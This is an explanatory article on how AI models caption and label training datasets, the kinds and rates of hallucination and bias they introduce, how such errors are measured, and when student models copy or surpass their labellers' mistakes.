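# Hallucination and bias in datasets labelled or captioned by AI models

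## How do models come to label and caption datasets?

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of items, such as photographs, video clips, recordings or web pages, each usually paired with some text. The text may be a label, which is a short answer like "cat" or "spam", or a caption, which describes the item in ordinary sentences. Developers split the dataset into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the labels or captions in the training set. Developers then check the finished model by comparing its outputs with the labels or captions in the test set, which they kept out of training. A wrong label can teach the model something false if it is in the training set, or cause a correct answer to be marked wrong if it is in the test set.

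People used to write most labels, or developers took them from the text beside an image on the web. Increasingly, AI models write them. The model that writes the labels, captions or answers is called the labeller, and a model that learns from them is called the student. Labellers hallucinate, meaning they state things that the image, the source text or the facts do not support. They also show social biases, such as guessing a person's job from their sex. How much of this reaches the student depends partly on what information the labeller received, which varies considerably between datasets.

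### Rewriting web captions

The largest image collections come from the web. LAION-5B, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Much web caption text is alt-text, which a page supplies for readers who cannot see the image, and it is often useless as a description. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), the report on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, gives three examples. A photograph of a bathtub was captioned "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", a quilt under an iron "is he finished...just about!", and a jar of rhubarb liqueur "23 (19 of 30) 1200". Even sensible captions tend to leave out objects such as a kitchen sink, the number and colours of objects, and the words on signs.

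Betker and colleagues therefore built a captioner, a language model that predicts a caption one fragment at a time from a compressed form of the image. The compression came from CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) that lie close together when picture and text match. Slightly simplified, training the captioner means maximising

$$L(t,i)=\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{j-k},\dots,t_{j-1};\,F(i);\,\Theta)$$

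where $t_j$ is the $j$-th fragment of caption $t$, $F(i)$ is the embedding of image $i$, and $\Theta$ stands for the captioner's adjustable parameters. The sum rises when the captioner gives high probability to the words of the existing caption. No term in it checks whether those words are true of the picture.

The first captioner was trained on existing captions and, like them, left out details. To correct this, Betker and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small, chosen set), once with captions that named only the main subject and once with long captions that also described background, style, colours and visible text. They then used the fine-tuned captioners to caption every image in their training set. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions (written by a model) and 5% original ones. They mixed in originals because the generator could come to depend on the captioner's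 habits, for example if every caption started with "a" or ended with a full stop. Generators trained on the new captions followed prompts better.

Developers can also use an existing model to caption images. In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) captioned about 100,000 images with GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input and writes text). They adapted the prompt to the source of the image, and for landmarks they requested the name and location as well as the appearance. To extend the set at an acceptable cost, they fine-tuned a captioner, Share-Captioner, on GPT-4V's output and used it to describe 1.2 million images. Ten volunteers compared the two models' captions on 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V's in 38.2% of cases and Share-Captioner's in 35.3%, and found the rest comparable. This is decent evidence that the captions read equally well,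 but weak evidence about accuracy, because people can prefer a fluent caption that describes an invented object.

### Writing questions and answers about images

A chatbot that discusses pictures needs examples of questions with good answers, which developers call visual instruction data. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early set for their model LLaVA. Their labeller was a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, so it never received the images. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that they used it because no strong model that handled images was publicly available.

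Liu and colleagues instead described each photograph to GPT-4 in text. For each image from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, they supplied five human-written captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each one. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a visual assistant "seeing a single image". It produced 158,000 samples, made up of 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises.

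One of their printed examples shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. The boxes list three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, and GPT-4's description gets these counts right. It also puts a backpack "near the left rear wheel", although neither the captions nor the boxes locate any wheel. It places another car behind the SUV and slightly to the left, but the boxes put all three other cars at or beyond the SUV's right-hand edge. GPT-4 had only the captions and the coordinates, so it could not check either statement against the photograph.

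Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, found wrong answers about colour and location in the LLaVA data and built a replacement with GPT-4V, which received the images as well as the bounding boxes. Their set has 220,000 instructions for 110,000 images. Replacing the LLaVA data with this set raised the score of the larger of their two student models from 35.4 to 40.2 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. But the smaller model's score fell from 85.9 to 84.0 on POPE, a test of whether models can tell if particular objects are present.

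Labellers also write at much greater length than people do, as figures from Chen and colleagues show:

| Dataset | Who wrote the captions | Did the writer receive the image? | Number of captions | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Caption | People | Yes | 118,000 | 52 |
| BLIP-LCS | BLIP, an earlier captioning model | Yes | 558,000 | 54 |
| LLaVA descriptions | GPT-4 | No | 23,000 | 609 |
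| ShareGPT4V | GPT-4V | Yes | 100,000 | 942 |
| ShareGPT4V-PT | Share-Captioner | Yes | 1.2 million | 826 |

A 900-character caption contains many more statements than a 50-character one, so it can be far more informative while also having more errors.

### Sorting text and setting tests

Models also label text. A classifier is a model that sorts items into fixed categories, and a cheap way to build one is to have a large language model label a sample of documents, then train a small model on those labels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a light Qwen-based model that assigns web documents to subject domains. The team used it to remove advertisements, promotional pages and clickbait. A mistake by such a classifier removes a good document or lets a bad one through, but doesn't add a false sentence to the training set. Nobody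 looking at the finished dataset will notice which good documents are missing.

Models also write test questions and answers. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) used Qwen3-VL 32B to generate five question-and-answer pairs per image in each category for an evaluation of captioning systems. Qwen3-VL 32B was also one of the systems evaluated, and a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-VL 8B, judged most of the tasks.

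Sometimes one model labels both the training set and the test set. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-4B to caption 100 million training images, 200,000 validation images (for checks during development) and a million test images. They used 50,000 of the test captions as prompts for every image generator being tested. To choose the captioning model, they had a language model score captions against human reference captions for 1,520 images. Annotators had produced those references by refining drafts from a vision-language model.

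### Labelling for another model or for a successor

In many of these cases, one developer's model labels the data used to train another developer's model. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, used Qwen2.5-VL 72B and several other models to recaption images for its own vision-language model, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025). The company found that captions from different models helped with fine-grained understanding.

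Developers can also use their current model to label data for its successor. According to its model card, OpenAI's speech recogniser *whisper-large-v3* was trained on one million hours of weakly labelled audio, whose transcripts may contain errors, and four million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2. Large-v3 makes 10 to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages, so a model can outperform the one that labelled most of its training data. How much the transcripts contributed to the improvement is unclear from this comparison, because OpenAI also changed the form in which the model receives sound. OpenAI still warns in the model card that Whisper may write down words nobody spoke.

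The Qwen team also used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, to prepare training data for Qwen3-VL. It fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version to rewrite web captions using both the image and the original text, and used the 72-billion-parameter version to transcribe regions of PDF pages. It also assembled 30 million samples for reading text in images without human annotation. Specialised models wrote the first transcriptions and Qwen2.5-VL refined them. A successor usually shares much of its predecessor's design and data, so it may also share its blind spots, whereas an unrelated model trained on the same output has at least some chance of not sharing them.

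The two arrangements overlap over time. Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language model, ShareGPT4V-7B, on their GPT-4V and Share-Captioner captions. *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations* (2026) then uses ShareGPT4V to caption four image datasets. It notes that the captions may contain hallucinations and that the new model's attention mechanism should filter them out. A mistake GPT-4V made in 2023 could have been copied twice by then.

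### Why developers do it, and how widely

The most obvious reason to use models is scale. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used about 1,500 H100 chip-hours to caption their whole collection, or roughly 67,000 captions per chip-hour. At a minute per caption, people would need about 1.7 million hours. In 2023, Share-Captioner produced about 1,100 captions an hour, on older chips and with longer captions.

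Price and speed also affect which model researchers choose as a labeller. Chandrasegaran and colleagues ruled out commercial closed models as too expensive. They then chose a small open model over a larger related one, which had scored slightly higher for overall quality (1.73 out of 2, against 1.68) but worked more slowly.

Better captions also improve the model trained on them. LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, scored higher on benchmarks after Chen and colleagues replaced 3.5% of its fine-tuning data with GPT-4V captions.

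In April 2026, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) described re-annotation by vision-language models as the industry standard for image generators. Other reports from that year support this, and show that captioning can involve several models. The text-to-image dataset *MONET* (2026) has captions from four models, including ShareGPT4V-7B. For the vision-language model *Mage-VL* (2026), developers recaptioned their image corpus with an automatically tuned prompt. During tuning, GPT-5 scored trial captions for 1,000 images, and a new prompt had to pass a check on 200 more.

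Models also caption videos. For *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), researchers captioned clips with an internal model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos. Retrieval improved but classification got worse, and they suspected the cause was repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the captions. They then had a small Llama language model rewrite each caption "vividly" in under thirty words. This removed the repetition, but it meant that a second model was labelling the clips based on the first model's captions.

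Alt-text is still in use. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to regenerate the captions for multimodal training, but trained the image encoder on the original alt-text.

The evidence is thinner for the leading commercial models. The European Union's template for training-data summaries requires developers to disclose synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and images from speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, including some unreleased Anthropic models, but gives no amounts. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project found no summary for 46 models, so nobody outside the companies can say what share of their training data a model wrote.

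### From a flower drawing to a faulty generator

Betker and colleagues describe how a captioning error can affect the image generator trained on the captions. Their captioner often supplied an invented genus and species for a botanical drawing, even when the correct Latin name was legible in the image. CLIP compresses the drawing into an embedding, which may already lose small print. The captioner then generates probable words, and a Latin name is probable in a caption for a botanical drawing. The drawing and the false name enter the training set as a pair. DALL-E 3 learns from such pairs, so a user who types *Arum dioscoridis*, a real plant, may get a picture of something else.

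Betker and colleagues attribute this to the captioner, and also blame it for DALL-E 3's trouble with phrases like "to the left of", since it described positions unreliably too. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not train a second generator on corrected names to confirm it. The captioner also sometimes left out the species when describing pictures of birds, so a generator could not learn the species' names from those captions. If the same captioner had written the captions of a test set, the invented plant name would count as correct, and a generator that had learned it could score better than one that had learned the real name.

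## What errors do models put into captions and labels?

A caption may mention an object that isn't in the picture, or get a real object's colour, number or position wrong. It may also misread a sign, name the wrong person or leave things out. These errors are more common than unusual ones such as the Latin plant names that DALL-E 3's captioner invented. When a model sorts text into categories, it typically errs by confusing two categories or using one of them too often.

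### Six kinds of wrong statement

In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) counted how often captions contain each of six types of error. Their dataset, VisionHall, has 6,854 captions that twelve models wrote for 4,759 images. On a crowdsourcing site, 211 annotators marked the wrong words and assigned each to a type.

| Type of error | Example | Share of errors, twelve models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
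|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "dog" for a cat | 42% | 30% | 40% |
| Attribute | "red" for a blue bicycle | 31% | 35% | 37% |
| Number | "three people" for four | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| Relation | "on the left" for a cup on the right | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Fact | the wrong name for a person or place | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Text | "Restaurant" for a sign reading "Hotel" | 3% | 12% | 9% |

These are shares of all errors, not error rates. GPT-4o's 12% for text doesn't show that it reads signs worse than the other models, because it may get more objects right, which would make misread signs a larger share of its errors. The table has no row for omissions because an omission leaves no word for an annotator to click on.

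Wada and colleagues used VisionHall to train and test a system, also named ZINA, that marks wrong words and suggests corrections. One model lists the suspect words and their error types, an ordinary program inserts tags around them, and a second model reviews each tag. ZINA scored 45.2 out of 100 on F1, which is higher when a system finds more of the errors and marks fewer correct words by mistake, while GPT-4o scored 29.4. Both received a detailed human description of the image to compare with the caption. GPT-4o still scored 27.0 without the image, so it was mostly comparing the two texts.

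### Scoring one caption

Suppose a photograph shows a woman with glasses sitting at a table. A laptop, two cups and a grey cat are on the table, and a plant and a calendar are behind her. A model generates this caption: "A woman sits at a table with a laptop, three cups and a book. A black cat lies on the floor."

Caption precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true of the image. This caption makes about ten statements. Six are true: that there is a woman, a table, a laptop, some cups and a cat, and that the woman is sitting at the table. Four are false: that there are three cups, that there is a book, that the cat is black and that it is on the floor. The caption's precision is therefore 6/10, or 60%.

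Caption recall is the share of what is in the image that the caption mentions. Here the photograph contains twelve facts worth listing:

- The caption gets six right, the same six as above.
- It gets three wrong, namely the number of cups and the cat's colour and position.
- It leaves out three, namely the glasses, the plant and the calendar.

Researchers disagree about whether a wrong description counts as a mention. In *CAPability* (2025), a benchmark for captions, it doesn't, which gives a recall of 6/12, or 50%. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, do count it, and call the result coverage. Their annotators described 300 images in detail, and the team broke each description into a checklist. A language model then marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned, and the scores are

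$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}+N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{correct}}+N_{\text{wrong}}+N_{\text{not mentioned}}},\qquad \text{Precision}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{correct}}+N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

For the invented caption, coverage is 9/12, or 75%, and precision is 6/9, or 67%. Precision has risen from 60% because the checklist doesn't include objects that are absent from the image, so the calculation leaves out the book. By this method, a captioner could invent many objects and still get a good precision score, as long as it described the real ones correctly.

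An older metric, CHAIR, covers exactly this gap and not much else. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The invented caption mentions six objects (woman, table, laptop, cups, book and cat), and one of them is not in the image, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/6, or about 0.17. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1, because the only caption contains a hallucinated object. If there were three more captions without one, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> would be 0.25. The wrong colour, number and position do not affect either score, and neither do the omissions.

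CHAIR also covers only the 80 kinds of object that annotators outlined in COCO, plus a list of synonyms. Candles aren't among them, so if the made-up object in the caption had been a candle instead of a book, both scores would have been zero.

Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's object outlines with its human captions to decide which objects were really present. With either source alone, the metric wrongly counted more objects as hallucinated, because people often leave objects out of their captions and the outlines for "dining table" don't include coffee tables. This is one of the few direct comparisons with human captions, and it shows that people's short descriptions are a poor record of what is in a picture, even when they are accurate.

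### How often captioners are wrong

In 2018, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Those captions were single sentences of about nine words, so the figures aren't comparable with rates for today's long captions.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. People checked, sentence by sentence, the captions that ten models wrote for images from COCO and a web collection. A sentence counted as wrong if any detail in it was wrong. The researchers excluded sentences that nobody could verify from the picture, such as remarks about a smell. The table below shows results for seven of the models, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

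| Captioner | Released | Sentences with an error | Sentences per caption | Wrong sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 7.6% | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.2% | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 9.9% | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | January 2024 | 19.1% | 6.9 | 1.3 |
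| Share-Captioner | November 2023 | 26.6% | 8.8 | 2.3 |

If Share-Captioner made errors at the same rate in its 1.2 million ShareGPT4V captions as in this test, those captions contain about 2.8 million wrong sentences. GPT-5 makes far fewer errors, partly because it makes fewer per sentence and partly because it writes half as many sentences.

Annotation errors make the figures for the best models less certain. When Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentences, they agreed with 97% of the annotations. A 3% annotation error hardly matters for Share-Captioner, but it is nearly half of GPT-5's measured error rate of 6.5%. The study also didn't check human captions, so it is unclear whether a person writing at this length would make fewer errors than GPT-5. Leading models have improved since 2025 and probably make fewer errors now.

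Most of the captioners also made more errors on illustrations and on images containing text than on photographs of buildings and scenery.

A caption can contain few errors and still leave out much of the picture. Among the open models that Liu, Wang and Zhang tested, precision ranged from 45.1% to 86.1% and coverage from 41.2% to 68.5%, and models that did well on one didn't necessarily do well on the other. The smallest InternVL3.5 model, with one billion parameters, covered slightly more of each picture than the eight-billion version (48.3% against 46.5%) but was less reliable. Commercial models generally scored high on both measures.

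### Why captioners describe things that are not there

Sometimes the words a captioner has already written make one continuation so likely that the model writes it whatever the picture shows.

Rohrbach and colleagues trained two extra models to study why captioning models hallucinate objects. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the previous words alone. Captioning models that hallucinated a lot tended to make the errors that the words-only model would have made. One wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. "Fork" was the words-only model's top prediction, but it wasn't among the image model's top predictions.

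Newer captioners have the same problem. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "no" about 10% of the time, and object detectors tended to support that answer. So in many of these cases, the model had described an object that it correctly identified as absent when asked. They also found that the probabilities of many words barely changed when they removed the image, but this is weaker evidence because they illustrate it with a single picture.

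Saito and colleagues similarly found that Llama 4 assigned higher probabilities to false sentences than to true ones when each sentence was paired with a random image, so that the picture gave little help. This makes datasets harder to clean, because the errors often read more naturally than the facts.

Many of the hallucinated objects are things that usually occur with what is in the picture. In Rohrbach and colleagues' data, captioners mentioned nonexistent laptops in pictures of cats and nonexistent chairs in pictures of dogs. Hallucinated sinks often followed the word "kitchen". Furniture made up 20 to 50% of all hallucinated objects, depending on the model. Captioners rely on similar associations when they infer a person's sex from their job.

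A labeller that never receives the image, like GPT-4 when it wrote the LLaVA descriptions, has to guess even more. Any detail it adds that wasn't in its input can only be what is typical for such a scene.

Training can also teach a model a fixed way of answering. Sun and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5 usually begins with "This image features" and starts a later paragraph with "In addition to". After the second phrase, the model has to list something more, even if the picture is nearly empty. The researchers suspect that it invents objects to complete the pattern. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the model on differently worded examples.

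Errors also lead to further errors. For example, a captioner that mentions a cat that isn't in the image could go on to mention a chair that isn't there either. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioner with a version of itself that they had barred from naming absent objects. After a hallucinated word, the rest of the sentence differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time.

Saito and colleagues found that errors in captions peaked in the second to fourth sentences and became rarer after the sixth. The first sentence usually gives a general overview and the last ones are often closing remarks, so they contain few details to get wrong. In a smaller comparison, Sun and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of captions by an older model, InstructBLIP.

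### Errors tied to something in the picture

A labelling mistake is random if it doesn't depend on the content of the item, and systematic if it recurs on items with a recognisable feature. If a desk in an image leads a model to report an object that isn't there, the same mistake should recur on other images of desks, which would make it systematic. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding systematic errors in a finished dataset without access to the model that wrote the captions. Its motivating example is a model that reports an enlarged heart whenever a chest X-ray shows a pacemaker. The two often occur together, so the report looks reasonable, but a pacemaker doesn't prove that the heart is enlarged.

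Symbal works in two stages. The first looks for the false statement:

1. It splits every caption into sentences and groups sentences with similar meanings.
2. A vision-language model checks each sentence against its image, and Symbal picks the group with the most mismatches.
3. A language model names what the sentences in that group have in common, such as "handbag".

In the second stage, Symbal looks for the visual feature. It takes the images whose captions contain the false statement, groups similar ones, finds the group with the most mismatches and names what those images share, such as "bus".

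To test this, the researchers made datasets with known systematic errors. They chose a feature and inserted false sentences into human-written captions and radiology reports, mostly where that feature was present. The resulting 420 datasets contain 1.7 million image-text pairs in total. They reuse only about 6,600 images, but each dataset has a different planted error or a different strength of association between the error and the feature.

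Symbal correctly named both the error and the feature in 63.8% of the datasets when it could make five guesses at each. The best alternative, giving a large language model a sample of the dataset and asking it directly, succeeded on 17.1%. Symbal succeeded on 69.7% of the datasets of everyday photographs but only 28.3% of the chest X-ray datasets, where a systematic error could do more damage. With only one guess at each, the figures fell to 49.2% and 6.7%.

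Varma and colleagues then applied Symbal to real captions by four models, and to 10,000 captions from ShareGPT4V. They found these patterns:

| Captions from | False mention | More common when the image has | Times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TV | a desk | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | handbag | a bus | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | chair | a television | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | TV | a computer monitor | 22.2 |
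| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | misread text | a sign | 4.6 |
| AyaVision-8B | vase | a couch | 17.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | white tablecloth | a table | 17.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | printer | a computer monitor | 121 |
| ShareGPT4V | black phone | a laptop | 48.5 |

The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 made almost the same mistake about televisions, so a larger model from the same family didn't fix it.

Some of these ratios are less surprising because a caption will rarely mention a tablecloth if there is no table, and a model is unlikely to misread a sign that isn't there. A ratio of 121 means that imaginary printers are very rare in pictures without a monitor, not necessarily that they are common in pictures with one. The ratios for handbags and vases are more informative, because there is no necessary connection between, for example, a bus and a handbag.

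The researchers confirmed Symbal's findings with counts from the same model that judged sentences inside Symbal, which is a weakness. A person checked the handbag example on all 215 images with a bus and agreed with the model in 96.3% of cases. The researchers report no such check for the other eight patterns.

### Wrong labels on text

It is difficult to say how often a model is wrong when it labels speeches as "populist", because people who read the same instructions often disagree about which speeches are. Errors are easier to count when the question can usually be settled, such as whether a photograph contains a handbag.

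Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with people on tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study they drew 100 texts and asked whether a particular category applied. Thirteen language models, the three researchers themselves (all PhD students) and 165 crowd workers labelled the texts from the same written instructions. They measured how well the three researchers agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

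$$\alpha = 1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The correction for chance matters when a category is rare. Suppose two people disagree on 10% of texts. If half the texts belong to the category, chance would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 0.8. If only a tenth do, chance would produce 18%, and alpha is about 0.44.

Apart from one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the researchers about as much as the researchers agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided the researchers, and clearer instructions increased agreement for both the models and the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's error.

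This is strong evidence against treating human reference labels (the human labels that a model's labels are checked against) as the truth. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was also one of the labellers, which is a possible objection, but the main findings held in a further test on three studies with their original, more detailed instructions.

A more serious problem is that agreement rates don't show the direction of the mistakes. If people split evenly on ambiguous texts while a model always answers "yes", the model can agree with each person about as often as people agree with each other, yet still produce too many "yes" labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can affect later analyses even when agreement is high. Its examples of systematic error include a model that always gives higher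 scores than people and one that does worse on the language of some demographic groups.

Random errors can skew the frequencies too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are spam and a labeller gets 5% of them wrong, whatever they contain. It misses 5 of the spam messages and marks 45 of the 900 other messages as spam. The dataset then has 140 messages labelled as spam, 40% more than the true number.

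The political science tasks were also fairly simple in form, since each had only two possible answers. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that models can match or beat crowd workers on relatively objective tasks, such as finding names in a text, but have trouble telling categories apart as the number of categories grows.

Some labelling tasks are difficult for both humans and models. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examined evaluative language, meaning the words writers use to express approval, feeling or judgement. Agreement was so low that neither the human labels nor the model labels were reliable enough to train a classifier.

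## When does a model copy the mistakes in its labels?

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. This depends mostly on whether the wrong labels follow a pattern that the student can learn.

### Why scattered mistakes cancel out

Suppose a classifier must decide whether an image shows a cat (class 1) or a dog (class 0). Let $p$ be the probability that "cat" is the right label, given everything visible in the image. The labeller flips each label with the same probability $e$, whatever the image shows. A "cat" label can then come about in two ways: the right label was "cat" and the labeller kept it, or the right label was "dog" and the labeller flipped it. The probability of a "cat" label in the training set is therefore

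$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e$$

The best decision is to answer "cat" whenever its probability is above one half. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If $e$ is below one half, then $1-2e$ is positive, so $\tilde p$ and $p$ lie on the same side of one half and the best decision stays the same. With $e=0.1$, images that certainly show a cat are labelled "cat" 90% of the time, and a student that learns this will still answer "cat".

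Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this property immunity. When a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the factor $1-2e$ measures how much of the original signal is left in them. A student needs more labels when the signal is weaker, and in their bounds it needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many for the same guarantee. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

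The result is different if the mistakes depend on the image. In any region where more than half the labels are wrong, $1-2e$ is negative and the labels favour the wrong decision. More data of the same kind only makes the student more confident in that decision. Zhu and colleagues prove that no learning method can reliably avoid errors in such a region from the noisy labels alone without a further assumption.

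### Ten thousand images with a thousand wrong labels

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images of cats and dogs, each image has one clearly right answer, but 1,000 of the labels are wrong. The table shows how accurate an ideal student would be on new images of the same kind, depending on which images are mislabelled.

| Where the 1,000 wrong labels are | Share of labels wrong there | Accuracy of the ideal student |
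|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all 10,000 images | 10% | 100% |
| Scattered over 2,500 snowy scenes | 40% | 100% |
| Scattered over 1,500 snowy scenes | 67% | 85% |
| On all of 1,000 snowy scenes | 100% | 90% |

The labels are 90% accurate in every row. In the first two rows, right labels outnumber wrong ones in every kind of scene, so the student learns the right answers. In the last row, it learns to label cats in snow as dogs and dogs in snow as cats, but it gets all other scenes right.

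In the third row, the student is less accurate than its labels. The labels were right for 500 of the 1,500 snowy scenes, but the ideal student follows the majority and gets all 1,500 wrong. A student can therefore make a systematic error more frequent as well as copy it.

These figures assume two classes, unlimited data and a student able to fit the pattern. The 10,000 images count as unlimited only because the pattern is so simple. With more than two classes, the right label only has to be more common than any single wrong label. If there are ten classes and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine, a labeller that is right 20% of the time is good enough in principle, because each wrong label turns up only about 9% of the time. If a labeller always confuses the same two classes, the limit is again one half.

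In the last row, a student that couldn't tell snowy scenes from others would be more accurate. It would have to give all images of cats the same label, and since 90% of their labels are right, it would label them all correctly.

The argument also depends on the student giving only its best answer. An image generator samples from everything it has learned, so a mistake in a small share of captions can still appear in some of its pictures.

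### How much the mistakes cost with limited data

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested both kinds of mistake with a realistic amount of data. They trained Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a message, such as which department should handle it. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote and labelled all 2,818 training messages and the 1,065 test messages. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. In most runs they picked the wrong option at random. In one run they always used the option that Laya was most likely to confuse with the right one, so questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords.

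| Wrong labels added to the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, always the most confusable option | 79.4% |

At the same error rate of 20%, the confusable labels lowered the score by 7.4 points and the random ones by 3.4. An ideal student with unlimited data would have lost nothing in any of these runs, since the right label was still the most common. The losses are mainly due to the small number of examples. With half the training set, 20% random errors lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, which fits this explanation.

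Each figure for noisy labels comes from a single training run, and the result for 10% is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. It is also unclear whether the confusable labels did more damage because they were plausible or because they all went to the same wrong option. A run with a fixed but implausible wrong option would have helped to settle this.

The mistakes of real labellers probably lie somewhere between the two kinds. Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test messages, and on the multiple-choice questions its labels differed from the originals in 33 cases. It chose the confusable option in 16 of these (48%), compared with the 27% expected by chance, but a stricter count reduces the 16 to 11.

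### Students that surpass their labeller

Few of a model's labelling mistakes are strictly random. Without deliberate randomness in its output, a model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same item, so something about the item determines the mistake. In practice, whether the student copies the mistakes depends on whether it can find the pattern from the data it has.

Researchers at OpenAI studied this by training strong models on the labels of weaker ones. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much of the gap between the two a student closed:

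$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{labeller}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student after training on correct labels. A value of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its labeller, and 1 means the wrong labels did not reduce its accuracy.

On 22 language tasks, students from the GPT-4 family almost always outperformed their labellers. Even when the labeller was very weak, they typically recovered more than 20% of the gap between its performance and what the student would reach with correct labels. The largest students often recovered over half. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students recovered only about 10%. In a test with images, the labeller was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A student built on DINO, a network trained on unlabelled pictures,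 reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones.

Burns and colleagues then kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. In one experiment on science questions, they built the labeller from a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of its answers. The student was hardly more accurate than the labeller, and it agreed with the labels more often than the labels were right, which means it had copied mistakes. When the same number of errors were placed at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

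In the most extreme version of the experiment, the labeller's answer was written into the question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"), which made copying trivial. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones. But when the student was much larger than its labeller, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that with infinite data a student would imitate its labeller perfectly. More data therefore helps the student average out random mistakes, but also gives it more chances to learn systematic ones.

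*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) tries to explain where the gains come from. It argues that a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% after learning from a labeller that is only 70% accurate because the two models have different knowledge. The study covered 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. If this explanation is right, a student would gain less from a labeller that closely resembles it, which would be a problem for developers who use a model to label data for its successor.

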